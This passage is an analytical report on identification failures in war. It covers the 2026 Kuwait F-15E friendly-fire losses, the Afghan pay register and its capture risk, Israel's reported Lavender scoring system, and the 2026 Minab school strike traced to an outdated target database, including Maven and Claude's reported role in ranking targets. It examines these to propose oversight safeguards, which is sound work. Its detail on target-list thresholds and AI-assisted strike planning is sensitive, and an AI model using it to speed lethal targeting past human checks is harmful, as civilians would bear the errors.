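A larger loss followed in 2026 during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. US Central Command said that three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at 07:03 local time on 2 March in an apparent friendly-fire incident. It said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command opened an investigation, according to Blick's *Plusieurs F-15 américains abattus par erreur au Koweït*.

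The Wall Street Journal reported that one Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 mistook the jets for enemies and shot down all three with three missiles, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert because of the drone attacks and reportedly classed the F-15Es as hostile when they appeared on radar. The newspaper cited three people who knew about the early findings, but Reuters could not confirm the account, as Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes. Central Command declined to comment further. Its phrase "Kuwaiti air defences" could mean either a fighter or a ground-based missile battery, so its account is compatible with the newspaper's.

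The investigation's findings do not appear to be public. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service listed all three jets as lost to friendly fire. This supports the basic account but does not explain the mistake. It is still unclear whether anyone queried the F-15Es by IFF, whether their transponders were working, or whether the Kuwaiti forces had a current list of American flights.

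The case therefore provides very little evidence about automation so far. If the newspaper's sources are right, a person fired each missile, and a single mistaken identification probably led to all three losses, because the pilot would have had little reason to question it between shots. A rule requiring a new, independent check before each launch could have saved the second and third jets.

### Limiting the power to fire when identification fails

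The Gettysburg case suggests that when a system loses the ability to identify friendly forces, it should alert the person or program about to fire, and its authority to fire should narrow automatically. The alert is needed because a missing reply is then no longer evidence of an enemy.

To do this, the system first has to detect its own fault. It could regularly query aircraft that the crew already know are friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter. Suppose again that 2 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply, independently of one another. The chance that three known friends all fail at once is

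0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008,

or eight in a million. If all three are silent, the interrogator is a far more likely cause than three broken transponders, although jamming could also explain it. The screen should then replace "no reply" with "unable to identify". It should do the same for position messages if every aircraft suddenly stops sending them.

The firing rules could change with the condition of the equipment. One possible version, for a ship defending itself and a carrier, is:

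| Condition of the equipment | Authority to fire |
|---|---|
| IFF and position messages have both passed recent tests | The normal rules apply. |
| One of them has failed | An unknown track also needs hostile identification from an independent source. |
| Both have failed | The ship must check with the carrier by voice before firing, unless a track matches a known missile and is about to hit. |

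On 21 December, the last rule would have required the Gettysburg's crew to ask the Truman about two aircraft that people on the carrier knew were coming in to land. Investigators found that the strike group had enough time, which suggests that such a call was practical.

The rule needs an exception for an imminent hit because a low-flying missile may leave too little time for a conversation. This exception is also the most dangerous part of the rule. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired under a similar exception after their computer mislabelled the jet. The ship should therefore base the exception on measurements such as speed and height, and never on the lack of an IFF reply.

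An enemy could exploit the rule by jamming IFF and then attacking while the ship's authority was limited. Commanders could reduce this danger by keeping a second ship ready with working equipment, or by restoring the normal rules once they had moved all friendly aircraft out of the area. They would also need to stop an intermittent fault from switching the rules back and forth, for example by having the system keep the limits in place until the equipment had passed several tests in a row.

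A ship with a fault lasting weeks would operate under tighter rules for that whole time. That would be inconvenient, but it would stop commanders from treating the ship as fully capable. The strike group might have given the air-defence job to another ship until the Gettysburg's equipment worked. Commanders might grow used to overriding the limits, so each override should need a named officer's approval and expire after a short time.

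It is unclear whether any navy or air force has adopted a rule like this, because armed forces keep many details of their firing rules secret. The US Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system since the shootdown and has started 15 training initiatives. Officials did not say whether the changes include an automatic warning that identification has failed, or tighter limits on firing when it fails. The closest known precedents are the 2003 restrictions on Patriot batteries, but these were not automatic, and American commanders ordered them after aircraft had already been lost.

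## Lists of people: Afghan army registers and Israel's Lavender system

Armed forces use registers of soldiers to decide who receives pay and an identity card, and they can use lists of suspected enemies to decide whom to bomb. The United States spent years trying to remove invented soldiers from the Afghan army's register. Some Israeli intelligence officers say the Israeli military used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected fighters, but the military denies using AI in this way.

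### Soldiers who existed only on paper

The United States paid more than $750 million a year towards Afghan army and police salaries in the last years before the Taliban took power in August 2021. Corrupt officials took some of that money by adding fictional people, known as "ghost soldiers", to the rolls and collecting their pay. Many soldiers had no bank account, so officials known as trusted agents collected their wages in cash and handed them out, which made it easy for an agent to keep a ghost soldier's wages.

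For years, attendance records did little to prevent this. Stars and Stripes' *US can't verify how money for Afghan troop salaries is being spent* (2015) reports that American investigators found check marks in place of signatures on one army roster in Herat, apparently all made by the same person. In some commands, up to a third of a unit's listed strength was missing when the investigators visited. The Star Tribune quoted the police chief of Helmand province saying that 40 to 50 per cent of the roughly 26,000 personnel assigned there did not exist when he asked for help during operations.

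The United States responded with the Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS), a database that the Pentagon commissioned in 2016 and reported spending $64.8 million on. Each record was to hold a person's name, father's name, date of birth, rank, unit and bank account. A separate Afghan database held fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. The contract required officials to check each identity card against this biometric database before issuing the card or entering it in APPS. The check should expose an invented person, because there is no one to scan, and a man who enrols twice, because his fingerprints are already on file.

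The weak point was the connection between the two databases. Clerks typed the biometric number into the pay record by hand, and APPS could not verify that the number was real. The U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019) found that APPS had accepted a record with a fake number. Clerks were also still entering recruits through an older program that allowed a row of question marks as a date of birth.

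The fullest account of the results is *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), an audit by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US watchdog for spending there. Among 175,195 army records, the auditors found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones, such as "X" and "0". One soldier was listed as having joined the army in 2050. The pay data also contained 7,714 identifying numbers that were missing from the biometric database, and the United States had paid at least $11.3 million to the people listed under them. Some of these people may have been real soldiers whose numbers a clerk had mistyped.

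### What fingerprint matching removed

In 2019 the American command began counting only people whom APPS listed as biometrically validated. Recorded strength fell from the previous quarter by 9,554 in the army and air force and by nearly 25,000 in the police, according to Stars and Stripes' *Afghanistan security forces strength at lowest level since 2015, US watchdog says*. The Afghan defence ministry denied that its army contained ghost soldiers, the Afghan broadcaster TOLOnews reported. Pentagon officials later told SIGAR that a further round of biometric checks, which began in August 2020, had removed more than 20,000 people from APPS, but they supplied no supporting documents.

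Neither figure measures the number of ghost soldiers. A name could disappear because the person was invented, or because nobody had yet scanned a real soldier at a remote post. A match proves only that someone with those fingerprints once enrolled, and he may since have deserted or died.

Stricter rules also excluded real soldiers. APPS treated a person as ineligible for basic pay if his identity card had expired or any of eight required fields was blank. In April 2019, it listed 74,560 army personnel as eligible, but that month's instructions to banks covered 181,384. The Pentagon attributed such gaps to routine staffing changes, and SIGAR could not establish how much expired cards had contributed. In September 2019, commanders worked around the register by paying $32.4 million for people who were not in APPS at all, which Pentagon officials said may have been meant to protect morale.

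An automated guard that relied on such a register would have let in anyone who had bribed a clerk to create a record, and it might have treated a soldier with an expired card as an intruder. Paymasters could correct a missed salary a month later, but an armed guard might have to decide within seconds, too soon for anyone to correct the record.

### The register after the Taliban victory

When the Afghan government fell, its military pay records became a potential way for the Taliban to identify their enemies. *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* (Bajak, 2021) reported that the Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS) held data on more than 700,000 members of the security forces, going back 40 years. *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (Human Rights Watch, March 2022) reported that it also recorded home addresses, relatives, and the names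 and addresses of two people who had vouched for each recruit. *The Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban*, an MIT Technology Review investigation reposted by Red Sky Alliance, reported that the system kept records after people left the forces and had no policy for deleting them, even if the Taliban took over.

Sources disagree about what the Taliban captured. A Pentagon engineer told Bajak that the Americans had erased the whole biometric database before they left. Pentagon officials told SIGAR that the APPS data had also been destroyed, but again provided no documents. A former Afghan official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to APPS. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had removed the servers. Sources also disagree about whether APPS could retrieve fingerprints.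 Bajak and Human Rights Watch describe the two databases as integrated, while SIGAR found that the electronic link was still unfinished when the government collapsed. SIGAR's finding is stronger because it comes from the command that ran the project.

The evidence is better for the portable scanners that American troops used to record and check fingerprints and irises. The National Security Archive (2021), citing The Intercept, reports that current and former US military personnel confirmed the Taliban had seized some. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases* notes that most biometric data was on remote servers that the scanners could not freely access. But two American servicemen told Human Rights Watch that each device could store at least several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person had worked for.

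One former Afghan commander said the Taliban held him for 12 days in November 2021 and scanned his fingers and eyes with such a device. They told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. It found no match, and they let him go. His account is strong evidence that the Taliban tried to use the scanners, but weaker evidence that they could identify people with them. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or forced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks of Taliban rule, but did not show that biometric data had led the Taliban to any of them. The Taliban could also have found them through the lists of names and photographs that fighters carried at checkpoints, or through neighbours who informed on them.

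The Taliban could have used the register against the people in it without altering any entries, because the same accurate record that got a soldier paid could also prove that he had served. Errors and lies, however, could protect people. A former deputy commander told Human Rights Watch that he had registered for his national identity card as a farmer because he had expected for years that the Taliban would get hold of the records. Five judges had hidden their occupation for the same reason. Voter registration stickers could also put people in danger. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* describes reports that the Taliban had set up checkpoints to look for these stickers and threatened to kill people who had them.

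Revocation does not help here, because nobody can give a soldier new fingerprints the way General Shelton's staff could replace a president's missing nuclear codes within minutes. The register's design has to provide the protection instead. Officials could delete the names of relatives and referees once they had vetted a recruit, and store fingerprints separately from names and addresses. Portable scanners could give only a yes-or-no answer and erase their stored profiles unless headquarters renewed their permission every day or two. This would create a kind of lockout, since a patrol that lost contact for longer could no longer use its scanners to recognise its own allies.

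### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, described Lavender in April 2024 in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. In their account, the process worked as follows:

1. Engineers trained the software on data about people whom the military already considered members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the two main armed groups in Gaza.
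2. The software searched surveillance data on Gaza's residents for similar features. Possible examples include sharing a messaging group with a known fighter and changing phones often.
3. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely he was to be a fighter.
4. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At the peak, about 37,000 people were above it.
5. An officer approved each target, in some cases after about 20 seconds, mainly by checking that the person was a man.
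6. Other software tracked the marked men and alerted officers when they entered their family homes, where the air force often bombed them.

About two weeks into the war, the military reportedly allowed officers to rely on the list, after analysts checked a random sample of several hundred people on it and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas.

The mistakes the officers described have fairly clear causes. Police and rescue workers communicated in patterns similar to those of fighters, and one source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry. Fighters' relatives were in regular contact with them. Some people had the same name and nickname as a fighter. Others were using a phone that a fighter had once owned, so his history was attached to them.

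If this account is right, people chose the threshold, approved the targets and dropped the bombs, and Lavender could not fire. But an officer who checked only a target's sex could not have noticed that the man was a policeman or had bought a second-hand phone, so human approval did almost nothing to prevent most of Lavender's errors.

### The Israeli military's denial, and later evidence

In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and in the military's own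 orders.

The statement also defended the strikes themselves, saying that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets. It said that commanders assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike, did not attack when the harm would be excessive, and chose weapons with nearby civilians in mind. It also said that most of the munitions were precision-guided, and that trained pilots used aircraft systems to aim the rest accurately. The military "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

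The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The Guardian reported the talk a week after the denial. In it, he described starting from a group of known militants, calculating features of the people around them, ranking the results and setting a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions. The talk shows that the unit had used such a method before the war, but not how carefully officers checked the results during the war.

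In February 2025, the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of finding a spreadsheet called "finals" attached to several people's files as incriminating evidence. It listed at least 1,000 students taking an exam. He said that the students might have become targets if he had not noticed. He caught the mistake because he opened the document and read it, which would be hard to do in 20 seconds.

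In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that named 47,653 Palestinians as members of the two groups' armed wings. As of May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, which was about 17 per cent of the some 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The Israeli military said the figures were incorrect. Even if they are right, they do not measure Lavender's accuracy. A child killed beside a correctly identified fighter is a civilian death but not an error in the list, and some of the dead may have been fighters whom Israel had never identified.

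### What an error rate of 10 per cent means

If one marked person in ten was wrongly marked, the list contained

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

people who were not fighters, and 33,300 who were. The figure does not mean that Lavender wrongly marked a tenth of Gaza's civilians. In a population of roughly 2.2 million, that would have been more than 200,000 people. The 3,700 errors amount to less than 0.2 per cent of the population. A system can therefore be right about nearly every civilian and still produce a list with thousands of errors, for the same base-rate reason that most silent aircraft near the Patriot batteries were friendly.

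The error rate also doesn't measure how many fighters the system missed. With the same 10 per cent of names on the list wrong, the system missed 6,700 fighters if there were 40,000 in total, and 26,700 if there were 60,000.

The error rate depends on who counts as a fighter. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4,000 of the 33,300 "correct" names belonged to police officers and rescue workers whom the analysts had counted as Hamas members. Under a definition that covered only people who fight, the same list would contain 7,700 errors, or 21 per cent. Membership of Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

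Sampling error matters less than this. With a random sample of 300 names, a measured rate of 10 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the number of wrongly marked people would be between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not correct a definition that was too broad. The measured rate also applied only to the list as it stood when the analysts checked it.

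### How moving the threshold changes the list

One of Abraham's sources said the number of marked people changed constantly because it depended on how officers defined a Hamas operative. Another said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, they attacked people with lower scores.

An invented population of one million, with 30,000 fighters, shows the effect.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Others marked | Share of marks that are wrong | Fighters missed |
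|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 | 300 | 2% | 15,000 |
| Middle | 24,300 | 2,700 | 10% | 5,700 |
| Low | 28,000 | 14,000 | 33% | 2,000 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 15,000 people to the list, of whom 3,700 are fighters and 11,300 are not. The error rate for the whole list rises to 33 per cent, but among the added names it is about 75 per cent. An officer who approves one of these names because an earlier test found a 10 per cent error rate greatly underestimates the chance that the person is not a fighter.

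Requiring a fixed number of targets each day makes this worse. As the air force kills the people with the highest scores, officers have to lower the threshold to meet the quota, and the list becomes less accurate. Commanders should instead set the threshold according to how much error they will accept, and let that determine the number of targets.

### Safeguards that are possible in war

A second source of evidence can greatly reduce the number of errors if it is independent of the first. Suppose that analysts look for another source on each of the 37,000 people, and that it confirms 90 per cent of the fighters but only 5 per cent of the non-fighters. The list shrinks to 29,970 fighters and 185 non-fighters, an error rate of about 0.6 per cent, but it also loses 3,330 fighters whom the analysts can't confirm. If both sources depend on the same phone, the second will confirm nearly all the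 errors that the phone caused.

Such a check takes time, but a strike on a man asleep at home is less urgent than intercepting a missile. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours. At one hour each, they take 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working 12-hour days could complete in about a month. The check is therefore practical for planned strikes on suspects at home, but not for soldiers under fire, who have to judge by what the people in front of them are doing.

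Expiry dates are also practical, since software can apply them automatically. The link between a person and a phone should expire within days unless new evidence supports it, because phones change hands. When an entry on a list of enemies expires, permission to attack that person should end, whereas an expired entry in a register of one's own soldiers should prompt a new check and leave the soldier protected in the meantime. Otherwise, a clerical delay could leave thousands of friendly soldiers unrecognized. Such a delay may have cut soldiers from the Afghan payroll in April 2019.

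Errors in a target list are much harder to correct than errors in a pay register. An Afghan soldier who missed his pay knew something was wrong and could complain, but a man on a secret target list does not know he is on it, and no army will publish the list so that he can appeal. Hospitals, rescue services and aid agencies could submit the names of their staff for protection, but that would create another register for an enemy to capture, and fighters could try to get themselves added to it. Corrections inside the military are easier. When an analyst finds that a file is an exam list, the system should remove it from every profile that uses it and recalculate those people's scores.

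Random audits are probably the most realistic safeguard, because they need few people and do not delay individual strikes. Ten analysts could spend an hour on each of 400 names in a 40-hour week. They should not see the scores, and should take extra names from just above the threshold, where errors are most common. They also need to sample people below it to learn how many fighters the system misses. Commanders should repeat the audit whenever they change the threshold or the definition of a fighter, and suspend use of the list if the error rate passes a limit set in advance.

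An audit of a database depends on access to facts outside it. In 2019, the American command in Afghanistan promised the Department of Defense Inspector General that it would sample records and physically inspect soldiers. Pentagon officials later said that the COVID-19 pandemic had restricted these inspections and left them unable to validate the data. In Gaza, analysts could rarely visit a suspect to ask who he was. They could compare names with captured documents, prisoners' statements and the results of earlier strikes. However, Abraham's sources said that when the target was a junior fighter, the military often skipped its usual check on whom the strike had killed.

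## The Minab school strike of 2026 and an out-of-date target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and their target data still listed the school building as part of the base.

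The building in Minab changed slowly and the changes were visible to satellites, so the US military had about a decade to correct its records. By contrast, errors in lists of people, such as those reported in Lavender, can appear within days when a phone changes hands.

Published death tolls differ. Military Times reported in March that at least 168 people had died, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, a total of 182. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In October, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Some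 of the disagreement may come from confusion over whether 168 was the total or the number of children.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. Outlook India reports that a second missile hit after frightened children had gathered around their teachers, while the Associated Press (2026) says only that at least one missile struck the school.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base inside one compound. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times found that workers had also removed nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. In an image from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard. It is unclear exactly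 when the school opened, but it had a website and was active on social media well before the war.

The Defense Intelligence Agency manages the US military's authoritative target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation in the Los Angeles Times, says the MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's auditors criticised long-standing deficiencies.

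Nearly all the public evidence about the error comes from unnamed officials. Their accounts suggest the following sequence:

1. The database classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility.
2. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off from the base, but nobody changed the entry.
3. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database.
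4. Reviewers looked at the building several times without updating the database.
5. The Defense Intelligence Agency sent its data to US Central Command with the building still coded as a military target.
6. Central Command officers used that data to produce the coordinates for the strike.

The Decoder also reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared. Even that imagery should have shown the change, so its age cannot fully explain the mistake. Someone also needed to compare the imagery with the database entry and be able to correct the entry.

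A similar error occurred in 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

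### Warnings that commanders set aside

In July 2026, CNN reported that the military's target-development software had flagged some of its data on Iran as years old and in need of checking. According to Antena 3's summary of the report, a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could join the strike list. Three people familiar with the process told CNN that senior commanders had approved targets despite the warnings. Two of them said the commanders had done so for "expediency" and that this had contributed directly to the strike on the school.

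Analysts had been trying to update thousands of entries before the war began. They started with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and mostly finished updating them in time. Fixed sites came later, and much of the information about them was more than ten years old.

This order made some sense, because a mobile launcher can move within hours and make its entry useless. But it ranked targets by their danger to American troops, without giving similar weight to the danger errors posed to civilians. A fixed building's occupants can change while its coordinates stay the same, so its entry can look reliable long after it has become wrong.

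Commanders also had a reason to attack many sites at once, because an enemy can move people and equipment after the first explosion. That reason was much weaker for a single building at a naval base. Commanders could have left the building out of the first wave and checked it the next day with little military disadvantage.

The commanders in 2026 reportedly overrode a justified computer warning, unlike the Patriot crews in 2003, who had trusted a false computer label. The warning concerned only the age of the data and did not identify a school, but acting on it would probably have led someone to look at a recent picture. The case therefore somewhat supports letting software block an attack until a person has completed a check.

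Such a block would be hard to use if it applied to most of the list. When hundreds of targets carry the same warning, officers cannot easily tell which are most likely to be wrong and may start approving them all. The software could rank the warnings by the age of the entry, the number of civilians living nearby and any sign of construction since the last review.

Other checks also failed to remove the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the base would have been a deliberate target, which planners select in advance and military lawyers can examine. People would normally review such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. But lawyers and reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it, so they could repeat the database's mistake. The safeguards over Iraq in 1994 had similarly depended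 on the same missing flight times.

American procedures also include target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command ordered vetting.

The military had cut the staff who help commanders protect civilians. About 200 people once worked on this mission across the armed forces, and the administration eliminated around 90 per cent of it, according to Straight Arrow News. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although officials later restored a handful of posts. No public evidence shows that the full team would have found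 the school, but one person could not have examined the surroundings of more than 1,000 targets in a day.

### What Maven does, and what staff expected from it

The Maven Smart System is a targeting and intelligence platform made by the American software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how a commander can use it to choose a target, find the best-placed unit and select a weapon. After an attack, the system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

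Maven also includes Claude, Anthropic's AI language model. Claude can scan and summarise documents, and Military Times says it also helps rank targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times says Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen some targets long before, so each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention. Sources disagree about how many targets came from the software. Military Times says that it generated hundreds of coordinates that day, while The Decoder says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets.

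According to Outlook India, Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Palantir's reply may accurately describe its obligations, but it also shows how a check can be missed when several organisations share the work. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data, Central Command was supposed to verify it, and some of its staff apparently thought the software would help them do so. It is unclear whether the warnings about old data appeared in Maven or in another program. A military that buys such a system should state in its contract which errors the software must detect, test it on those errors, and tell operators which checks they must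 still do themselves.

Maven's accuracy figures are of little help here. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and fewer than 30 per cent in bad conditions such as poor weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those tests measured how well the software recognised objects in images. A stored coordinate can pass through a targeting system without the software recognising anything, and even a perfect image classifier would not help without a recent image of the building.

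### Human error and reliance on AI

The first accounts mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officers and others told Albergotti that intelligence analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add them to the database. He argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information and even a simple internet search could have found the school.

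Later reporting gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that human approval offers little protection when officers have too little time to question software and strong incentives to accept its output. It also says that Claude appears to have identified the school as a target. That claim has much weaker support, and one of the two sources cited is a Guardian article whose title says that AI "got the blame".

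AI did not create the original error, because the database entry was already wrong by 2016 and the Pentagon did not begin Project Maven, the programme that became the Maven Smart System, until 2017. AI could still have made the error harder to catch if officers skipped checks because they believed Maven would do them, or because it supplied targets faster than they could review them. The later reports suggest that this happened, but they rely on unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation.

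Albergotti's argument also needs a qualification, because processing more information prevents an error only if the system has access to the right information and somebody acts on what it finds. An AI system might well have found the school if someone had told it to search for schools near every target. But Maven was already in use, and no public account suggests that anyone gave it that task or that it flagged the school.

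In this case people built the list, approved the target and launched the missile. A system acting alone on the same entry would probably have attacked the school too, and faster. Its designers could have prevented this by making it stop whenever an entry was too old. But they could instead have programmed it to ignore warnings about old entries during the first days of a war, which would have made a permanent rule of the choice commanders reportedly made.

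Commanders remain responsible even though the software's role is uncertain. Karen Gibson, a retired lieutenant general who once directed intelligence at Central Command, said that a commander would ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". Human Rights Watch notes in *Iran* (2026) that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and it considers the strike a violation even if nobody meant to hit a school. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible. The US government denied the mission's claims.

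### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, two initial damage reviews indicated that the United States had hit the school. Analysts would normally then carry out a third, more thorough review of all the intelligence, but nobody had ordered one by early July, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it, but other sources said both could have gone ahead together.

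The Pentagon gave that investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April. The official said Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. CNN's sources said Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see the information from interviews, although it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. If they are right, the military repeated part of the original failure, because known information about a dangerous error again did not reach the people choosing the next targets.

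President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the attack. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but said he doubted a conclusive report was possible. By mid-October the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

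On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian news site 72news.ru summarised an article in The Atlantic and reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December.

In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft would seek to compel the release of reports on Minab and other cases of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October, so neither requirement was law yet.

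Under the House wording, the 30 days begin only when the Pentagon completes the report, so officials can postpone the deadline by saying the investigation is unfinished. A fixed calendar date, with an interim report if work continues, would be much harder to avoid.

### Keeping target data current

The most basic remedy is one authoritative record for each site, connected to every tool in which analysts record changes. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one, according to The Decoder. The system must also be able to split an entry in two when part of a base becomes a school, so that planners can keep the base on the target list and protect the school. An error or a hacker's change in a single record would reach every user, so the record should keep every earlier version, with the name of the person who made each change and the evidence for it.

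A reported correction should take effect before the database's managers finish reviewing it. If an analyst reports that a military building may now be a school, the system could suspend permission to attack it and send the report to a named reviewer. The analyst should be able to see whether the reviewer accepted the change. Under this rule, the analyst's 2019 note would have created a temporary block that someone had to lift before the strike.

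Some targeting experts also suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. This could find schools and hospitals that analysts have missed, but an enemy could list a barracks as a school. A public listing should therefore trigger a review by a person rather than permanently remove the target.

An age limit would address changes that nobody has reported. Suppose that a share *r* of listed military sites passes into civilian use each year. After *t* years without a review, the chance that an entry is wrong is

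1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

If *r* is 0.5 per cent (an invented figure), the chance is 0.5 per cent after one year and about 4.9 per cent after ten. A list of 1,000 targets would then include about five civilian sites if its data were one year old, and about 49 if they were ten years old. Sites in growing towns change faster than those in a desert, so their limit should be shorter.

An entry past its limit should not be used to authorise an attack until someone has checked it against a recent image. In Minab, even a two-month-old image would have been enough, because the courtyard was full of people in December 2025. An image taken on a holiday might have shown an empty playground, but the sports field and public entrances would still have been visible. An image from above may show nothing unusual about other buildings, such as a clinic inside an old barracks, so reviewers would need a second source.

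The checks would take less work than the pace of the war might suggest. If comparing images takes half an hour per target (again an invented figure), 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. The White House said US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Checking 13,000 at the same rate would take 6,500 hours, or about 17 analysts working ten hours a day throughout that period. Moving targets would need different checks, and suitable images would not always be available, but the calculation suggests that the amount of skilled labour needed did not by itself make verification impossible.

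Commanders would still need an exception for a site that was about to launch an attack, and a named officer would have to answer for each use of it, as with overrides of a ship's firing limits. Wanting to begin the war quickly should not qualify on its own, because the exception would soon apply to every target on the list.

Even with a correct record, an attack on the base could still have endangered the school, which stood less than 100 yards away. Planners who knew about the school could have attacked at night, chosen a smaller weapon or avoided the buildings closest to it. The database should therefore also record protected sites near each target.

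Regular tests could show whether these safeguards work. Examiners could take a training copy of the target list, add several sites that have become schools or clinics, and count how many the staff and software catch before approving a simulated strike. They should run the test at the pace of a war's first day, when officers are most tempted to skip the checks.

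## Four equipment faults: a clock, a battery, a computer chip and an anti-aircraft gun

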